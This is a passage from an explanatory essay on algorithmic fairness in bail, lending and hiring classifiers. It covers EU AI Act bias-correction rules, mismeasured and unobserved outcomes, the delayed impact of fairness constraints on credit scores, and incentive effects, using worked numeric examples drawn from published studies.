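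Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. These providers may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They can't pass the special-category data on to others, and they have to delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

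Group-specific training weights are an obvious use of this exception, but the duty to delete the data makes it hard to check whether the weights still work. Amsterdam's weights balanced the errors in old cases but not among new applicants. To detect the same problem, an agency that had deleted its data on ethnic origin would have to collect new data and justify doing so.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One of its proposals was to extend the exception for correcting bias beyond high-risk systems. The European Parliament adopted the amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, and governments gave final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). In *A Frozen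 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

The changes to the GDPR are proceeding separately and more slowly. Member states agreed on their position only on October 21, 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that their position would make it easier to train AI on personal data but would weaken privacy.

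However broad the exception becomes, it lets providers process the data but doesn't authorize them to treat people differently. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. It also lets member states take some positive action to compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. A provider could therefore use ethnic data lawfully to compute its weights and still face a claim from a rejected applicant who would have been accepted without those weights. The word "correct" in Article 10(5) suggests that lawmakers expected providers to change their models in response to the data, but the article doesn't specify which corrections are lawful.

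## What if the recorded outcomes are wrong or respond to the decisions?

Even an agency that may lawfully use group data has to train its classifier on recorded outcomes. The error costs φ_g and ψ_g represent how bad each kind of mistaken decision is, but they can't be used to check whether a recorded outcome is true. If police arrest an innocent man after his release, the data list him as a reoffender. Weighted training then gives his case the weight for reoffenders and moves the scores of similar defendants towards detention. Raising φ_g doesn't correct this, because it adds weight only to people recorded as law-abiding.

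### When arrest stands for offending

Suppose police arrest every offender in group 1 but also wrongly arrest a share e of the non-offenders. A defendant with a true risk of η then has a recorded risk of

η + e(1 − η).

If the planner wants to detain people whose true risk is above c, the right threshold on recorded risk is

c + e(1 − c).

This threshold is 55% when error costs are equal and e is 10%. A court that keeps it at 50% detains everyone in group 1 whose true risk is above 44%. The table shows the correction for other thresholds and the cost ratio that would produce the same decisions without changing the data.

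| Threshold on true risk | Threshold on recorded risk | Stated φ_1/ψ_1 | φ_1/ψ_1 that corrects the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 55% | 1 | 1.22 |
| 67% | 70% | 2 | 2.33 |

The correction matters most when the threshold is low, because few people at that level of risk are offenders and false records make up much of their recorded risk. The last column gives another reason decisions alone can't reveal a planner's values. A φ_1 of 1.22 may mean that the planner considers needless detention worse for group 1, or that the planner distrusts the arrest records.

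Police also miss offences. If they fail to arrest a share m of offenders, the threshold on recorded risk becomes c(1 − m) + e(1 − c). Suppose they miss 30% of offenders in group 0 and wrongly arrest nobody there. A defendant with a true risk of 45% then has a recorded risk of 50.5% in group 1 but 31.5% in group 0, so a court with a single threshold of 50% detains only the defendant in group 1. An audit based on the same records won't reveal the problem, because it counts a flag on a wrongly arrested person as correct.

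### How much the planner has to know

Rambachan and colleagues reply that the planner can correct the predictions using prior beliefs about the bias, as with biased performance reviews in hiring. They call this an "easy solution". It is easy if the planner knows e, because a recorded risk of r corresponds to a true risk of (r − e)/(1 − e).

But e can't be estimated from the records. Rambachan and colleagues note that, once the rate of the measured outcome is fixed, the training data are equally likely under every possible relation between the two outcomes. Suppose a defendant in group 1 has a recorded risk of 55%, and the court believes that e is between 0 and 20%. The true risk is then between 44% and 55%. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on whether e is above or below about 9%. More arrest records would make the 55% more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for e.

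The planner also needs a value of e for each kind of defendant. If police wrongly arrest 20% of non-offenders in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and none elsewhere, the threshold on recorded risk should be 60% in those neighbourhoods and 50% elsewhere, so a uniform threshold of 55% would be wrong in both places.

This doesn't refute equity irrelevance, which takes the planner's beliefs as given. A court could learn something about e by having investigators re-examine a random sample of arrests. Without such evidence, two officials who agree about the harm of each error can still disagree about whom to detain. They should at least state their estimate of e separately from their value judgement, φ_1, so that others can challenge each on its own.

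### Outcomes that nobody observed

A court never learns whether the people it detained would have reoffended. This can distort the estimates if, as Baughman acknowledged, judges know things that the data don't record.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical records, 40 made threats at the hearing and have a 70% risk of reoffending, while the other 60 have a 20% risk. The judge detains the 40, and 12 of the 60 released defendants reoffend. A classifier trained on the released defendants estimates the risk at 20%, but the true average for people with this record is 40%. If the threshold for detention is 30%, the classifier releases all 100 and about 40 reoffend. Counting the detained as law-abiding lowers the estimate further, to 12%. Changing the error costs can't correct the estimate because the missing cases have no outcomes to weight.

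Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researcher takes the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had detained them. If 9 of the remaining 70 reoffend, compared with 14 of the strict judges' 70, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges. The comparison is fair because both kinds of judge see the same mix of defendants, including those who make threats.

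In a broader simulation, the study found that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because the simulation had to fill in outcomes for people the judges had detained.

The comparison between judges can show what happens when an algorithm detains people whom lenient judges released, but not what happens when it releases people whom even those judges detained. A planner who adopted the very high thresholds implied by Stevenson and Mayson's survey would release many such people, and would have no recorded outcomes from which to estimate the risk.

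Missing outcomes also affect the false-positive rate, because nobody can observe which detained people would not have reoffended. Random assignment of defendants to judges allows an estimate. If 20% of released defendants in a group reoffend under judges who release 60% of the group, and 25% under judges who release 80%, a straight line through these points suggests that 30% would reoffend if judges released everyone. An analyst can use that figure to estimate how many detained members of the group would not have reoffended. This estimate assumes that the line stays straight above the 80% release rate.

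### Predicting an outcome or the effect of a decision

A court with perfect forecasts can also make the wrong decisions if detention doesn't prevent the predicted offence. The cost threshold assumes that it does, but the two-year outcome in the Florida data doesn't fit that assumption.

In the earlier dollar example, two months in jail cost $14,000 and a new crime cost $42,000, so the threshold was 33%. That threshold should apply to the *reduction* in risk that detention achieves.

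| | Risk over two years if released | Risk over two years if detained | Reduction | Value of reduction | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 60% | 50% | 10 points | $4,200 | release |
| Defendant B | 40% | 2% | 38 points | $15,960 | detain |

A classifier that ranks defendants by risk puts A above B, although detaining B does more good. If jailing a third defendant makes him lose his job and raises his risk of reoffending from 40% to 45%, detention is harmful even if he is certain to be among the reoffenders in the data. The false-negative cost for people like him would have to be negative, but the training method of Babii and colleagues doesn't allow negative weights.

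Rambachan and colleagues briefly allow for this by letting the outcome of interest be the change in a person's wellbeing from entering the programme. Under their result, the planner should then predict that change as accurately as possible. But each record shows what happened under only one of the two decisions. To estimate the change, the planner needs an experiment, like the random rollout of PROGRESA, or something close to one. Suppose that, per 100 defendants, strict judges detain 20 more than lenient judges, and the defendants commit 38 offences over two years instead of 40. Each additional detention then prevents a tenth of an offence on average, which is too little to justify detention at these costs.

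### Loans that harm the borrower

The analysis so far has assumed that a classifier's decisions don't change the people in the data. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. A customer's score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan, falls by 150 after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it maximises profit by lending only when that chance is above 80%. This rule doesn't lower either group's average score, because the bank lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise.

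A fairness constraint can. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The table shows what happens as the bank approves more of them, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Share approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6 |

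If the bank has to approve equal shares of both groups, and the other group is larger and has better credit, the common rate may well be 70%. The constraint then lowers the scores of the group it was meant to help. Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough and lending to it at the other group's rate would lower its scores. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay can also lead the bank to lend too much to the disadvantaged group. It can instead reduce lending to that group if the bank was already approving a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's.

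They tested the rules on American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When the loss was ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered it. They assumed how many points borrowers gain by repaying and lose by defaulting, so the test shows that the harm can occur with realistic scores, but not how often it does.

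Fixed error costs avoid this mistake if they include the harm to the borrower. Here a flag means refusal. A borrower loses 75 points if refused a loan they would have repaid and 150 if they receive a loan and default, so refusal is better for them when the risk of default is above one third. The bank's costs for the same errors are 1 and 4, which put its threshold at 20%. Any weighted average of the two sets of costs gives a threshold between these values, so people with a 60% risk of default are refused. To approve them, a planner would have to treat a wrongful refusal as at least 1.5 times as bad as a default, although the borrower loses only half as much from it.

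Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, this would mean approving 40%, and the bank would lose all its profit from the group. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) makes the delayed effect a constraint instead. Its method uses a measure of how an earlier model later affected each person to search for the most accurate new model whose delayed impact meets a stated standard.

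Errors in the records make fairness constraints look better. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group with or without a constraint, so a constraint that increases lending is less likely to increase it too much.

### When a fairer rule is also cheaper

The lender may also gain from later changes in scores. Valdrighi and colleagues compare lending rules that give different weights, from 0 to 1, to fairness and to the lender's loss. In their main version, fairness means reducing the loss of whichever group is worse off. They choose each rule using today's applicants, let the decisions change everyone's scores, and then apply it to the changed population.

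Their central theorem gives a condition under which, instead of a small fairness weight, some larger one gives a result at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The condition concerns applicants from the disadvantaged group at the lender's break-even point, where approving and refusing have the same expected cost. It holds if approval leaves these applicants, on average, in a state that is cheaper for the lender than the state refusal leaves them in. Lowering the threshold slightly below break-even costs the lender almost nothing, because the extra applicants are nearly worth approving anyway, and the improvement in their later scores is much larger than that cost.

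Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%. Suppose also that repaying one loan raises a marginal borrower's chance of repayment to 93%. By the theorem's formula, approving this borrower saves the lender an expected 5 × (0.93 − 0.83) = 0.5 in the next round.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 credit scores. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal by 50. The lender's own threshold for Black applicants was about 655.

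| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are too small | Threshold for Black applicants at the smallest weight that isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants didn't change. When the goal was instead to equalise refusal rates, the rule also refused more white applicants, who were the majority, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness. The assumption about refusals matters for borrowers too. With a gain of 75 points for repaying, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44%. If refusals left scores unchanged, as in the 2018 model, the figure would be 67%.

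The most important result for error costs is that expected loss can fall when a decision harms a person, because the harm can make that person easier to classify. Suppose either error has a loss of 1 and correct decisions have no loss. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gives the lender an expected loss of 0.5 under either decision. Suppose the lender approves the applicant, and that repayment leaves the chance of repaying the next loan at 50% while default lowers it to 20%. After a default, the lender can refuse the applicant next time with an expected loss of only 0.2. The expected loss in the next round is therefore 0.35 instead of 0.5, although the applicant is no better off and may be much worse off.

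In a simulation where scores could only fall, Black applicants became less likely to repay as the weight on fairness rose, and the lender's loss from errors went down. A second loss function counted a repaid loan as a gain of 1, a default as a loss of 1 and a refusal as 0. It led to identical lending rules, but the loss it measured did not fall.

The choice of baseline didn't affect decisions in the German loan example, where the population was fixed, but it matters once decisions change the population. A planner who compares policies over time has to count the value of correct decisions as well as error costs, including how a correct refusal affects the person refused.

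### When people respond to the classifier

People may also change their behaviour because they expect the classifier to judge them. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model job applicants who decide whether to acquire a qualification. If the job is worth w, and the employer hires a share T of qualified applicants and a share F of unqualified ones, a person invests when

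cost of qualifying < w(T − F).

The employer then updates its rule to suit the new applicants, and the cycle repeats. Its gain from a good hire and its loss from a bad one stay fixed.

Fixed error costs can trap a group in this cycle. Suppose two groups have the same abilities, and the employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one, whichever group the worker belongs to. The employer uses a test that 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants pass. Half of each group can qualify at a cost below 0.5w. If 40% of a group is qualified now, 64% of those who pass are qualified, so the employer hires everyone who passes. The incentive to invest is then 0.5w, and the qualified share rises to 50%. If only 20% of a group is qualified now, 40% of those who pass are qualified, so the employer hires nobody from the group. Nobody then has a reason to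 invest, and the qualified share falls to zero.

Using a separate rule for each group causes the trap here. If the two groups are equally large and the employer must treat them alike, it hires everyone who passes, and both groups reach 50%. The 2019 paper proves more generally that separate rules can hurt a group that starts with few qualified members, unless the employer can assess qualifications almost perfectly. It also finds that subsidies for acquiring qualifications help the disadvantaged group in either case.

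Group-specific error costs offer another way out of the trap. If the planner counts a wrongful refusal in the second group as more than 1.5 times as bad as a bad hire, the employer's rule accepts those who pass the test, and the group's qualified share rises to 50%. The planner can then return to equal costs without changing who is hired. The right costs are temporary here, and a planner who judged them by today's applicants alone would see only the extra bad hires.

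*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) uses nearly the same condition for people deciding whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law. The private cost of complying varies from person to person, and w is now the stakes, or how much better a favourable decision is than an unfavourable one. The share of a group that complies, which is its base rate, therefore depends on the classifier and the stakes, so a government may be able to make base rates equal across groups. The proof that a tool can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value applies only when base rates differ.

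In their method, the designer first equalises the error rates, if necessary by making some decisions partly at random, and then adjusts each group's stakes until both groups comply equally often. They prove that, for any two groups, some combination satisfies both criteria without discouraging compliance in either group.

Using different stakes to equalize compliance treats the groups unequally in another way. Suppose the cost of complying averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and T − F is 0.5. If the stakes are 2 for everyone, 84% of group X and 50% of group Y comply. Raising the stakes to 4 for group Y brings its rate to 84% too, but a wrongful fine, for example, might then be twice as large for its members.

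Penn and Patty prove that equal stakes can't produce equal compliance when one group's costs are higher throughout. When the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can produce equal compliance, but sometimes by lowering it in both groups. In one of their examples, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any classifier. The only equal stakes that close the gap punish compliance, which reduces both rates to 16%.

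Changing the stakes also changes the error costs. If a fine doubles for group Y, so does much of the harm from imposing it by mistake. Keeping φ_Y at its old value understates that harm, but raising it moves the cost threshold and may undo the equal error rates from the first stage, so the planner has to choose the stakes and the error costs together. Penn and Patty limit their model to behaviour that people can still change, which excludes a defendant's past criminal record, one of the main inputs to a bail classifier.
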